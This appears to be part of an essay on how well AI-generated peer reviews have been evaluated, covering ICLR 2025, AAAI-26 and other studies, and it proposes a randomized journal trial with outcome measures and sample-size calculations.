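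### Did the decisions get better?

At ICLR 2025, selection for feedback made no significant difference to papers' acceptance rates or to the average change in scores. The difference in acceptance rates was 1.5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.3 to 3.3, so feedback could still have raised the acceptance rate by as much as three points.

The acceptance rate is a poor measure of the quality of a conference's decisions. If better reviews led a conference to reject ten flawed papers and accept ten good ones instead, the rate would stay the same. If the rate rose, someone would still have to check whether the additional papers deserved acceptance.

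Stanford Impact Labs compared its AI rankings with funding decisions from the previous four years. Across more than 200 applications, the AI system was about as good as the generalist reviewers at identifying the proposals that were eventually funded. The comparison favoured the generalists, because a proposal normally had to get past them to be funded, so the AI's result is impressive unless its literature searches turned up announcements of past awards. But ranking an excellent proposal highly counted against the AI if the generalists had rejected it, so the comparison can show that the AI would have made similar choices, but not that it would have made better ones.

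The blinded cardiology study has the same difficulty. Zancanaro, Giannopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *AI as a peer reviewer*, describe agreement with the final editorial decision as the endpoint that ultimately matters. Of the 40 manuscripts they used, the journal had accepted 20 and rejected 20. The editors presumably had the human reviews when they decided, which gives those reviews an advantage in any test of agreement. An AI review that disagreed with the decision might have been wrong, or it might have led to a better decision if the editors had seen it.

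AAAI-26 could have provided better evidence, but every paper received an AI review, so there was no comparison group. If the organisers had withheld the AI review from a random tenth of papers, they could have compared about 2,300 papers with the rest.

### Has anyone tested AI reviews in a normal review cycle?

Li argued at the end of October 2026 that nobody had evaluated how AI reviews affect a standard review cycle in a realistic setting. He defines a standard cycle as one in which authors must answer every comment, whether a person or an AI wrote it. He had read several well-known studies and asked Claude and Gemini to search for more, and they found about 20.

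On his definition, none of the studies described here contradicts him. AAAI-26 used real submissions, but authors didn't have to answer the AI reviews point by point. The ICLR experiment was randomised and took place during real reviewing, but its system commented on human reviews and didn't review papers. Lemberger and colleagues supplied their AI reviews after the human reviewing was over. Brian and colleagues tested error-spotting, which Li considers very different from normal reviewing in the life sciences.

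Taken more broadly, his claim is too strong. *The AI Review Lottery* (2024), which *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* cites, found that AI-assisted reviews raised papers' scores and acceptance rates in real peer review. King and Worthington cite the same study as evidence that AI can be too lenient. But it was a retrospective study of reviews in which people had chosen to use AI, so it isn't the controlled test Li wants. Higher acceptance rates also don't show whether the right papers benefited.

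Li also concludes that AI reviews are generally not better when authors or reviewers are the judges, which is hard to reconcile with the AAAI-26 survey. He is more convincing when he says that the answer might change if authors had to respond to every point. Suggestions are pleasant to receive when authors can freely ignore them, but thirty compulsory replies could take days, and the surveys so far don't show whether authors would consider that time well spent.

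### A trial that would answer the question

*The BMJ*, *BMJ Open* and *BMJ Medicine* have run a similar trial. They tested whether it helps to add a librarian or information specialist to the reviewers of a systematic review, a paper that gathers all the research on a question. *Improving peer review of systematic reviews* describes how the researchers randomly assigned 400 real submissions to receive the extra reviewer or not. They randomized separately for each journal, in blocks of four, to keep the two groups balanced. The outcomes were how well the papers reported their literature searches and how likely those searches were to be biased.

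A trial of AI reviews could randomly assign manuscripts to three groups. The first would get the usual human reports, the second would get an AI review in place of one of those reports, and the third would get the usual reports plus an AI review. The trial needs both AI groups because an AI review might be a useful addition but a bad replacement.

Authors in all three groups would have to answer every comment. If the journal intends to label AI reviews in future, it should label them in the trial too. The specialists who assess the results should not know which group a manuscript belonged to. The journal would also have to ask its human reviewers whether they had used AI, because if many had, the groups would be more alike than they seemed.

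The trial should measure at least these outcomes:

- **Revisions.** Specialists compare the submitted and revised versions of each paper and judge how much it improved.
- **Decisions.** A separate panel reads a sample of the papers, with more time than editors usually have, and says which ones the journal should have published.
- **Errors caught.** Specialists list the serious errors in each submitted manuscript, then check which ones remain at the end. An AI model shouldn't do this alone, since it might miss the same errors as the AI reviewer.
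- **Time spent.** Authors, reviewers and editors record their hours, including any spent answering wrong or trivial comments.

The researchers should measure how many manuscripts the journal published with a serious error, as a share of all the manuscripts they assigned, including those the journal rejected. If the AI reviews led editors to reject many flawed papers, comparing only the accepted papers would be unfair because the two groups would contain different kinds of paper. A journal could reduce the share to zero by rejecting everything, so the trial must also check what happened to the sound papers.

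The number of manuscripts depends on the size of the effect. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two shares, *p*₁ and *p*₂, at the usual 5% level, each group needs about

*n* = 7.84 × (*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

If the journal would normally publish 30% of the manuscripts with a serious error, and an additional AI review cut that to 20%, a trial would need about 290 manuscripts in each group to detect the difference. With 200 in each group, as in the BMJ trial, the share would have to fall to about 18%.

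Testing whether an AI review can replace a human reviewer requires a larger trial, because the journal would need evidence that the AI review is not much worse, and failing to find a difference doesn't establish that. To rule out an increase of more than five percentage points when the true share is 30% in both groups, each group would need about 1,300 manuscripts. Only large journals, or several working together, could run a trial this large. The three BMJ journals sent out 2,670 manuscripts for review in the eight months of their trial. If each editor handles many of the manuscripts, the trial would need somewhat more of them, because decisions by the same editor tend to be alike.

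Even a successful trial might not predict the results a few years later. Editors who read AI reviews carefully during a trial may start to skim them or, worse, rely on them without checking. Authors may learn to write for the AI reviewer, as some AAAI-26 respondents worried. The rewriting experiment by Baumann and colleagues suggests that this would be easy, and *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool* (Ananya, 2026) reports the same weakness. Overlap among AI reviewers would also matter more if many journals used the same model, because a rejected paper would get much the same criticisms wherever its authors sent it next.

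A journal that adopted AI reviews could keep testing them by withholding them from a small random share of manuscripts, perhaps one in twenty. With so few manuscripts in the comparison group, the journal might need years to detect a change in serious errors, but a change in the time people spend would show up much sooner. The journal would also already have a comparison group whenever the developer replaced the model.
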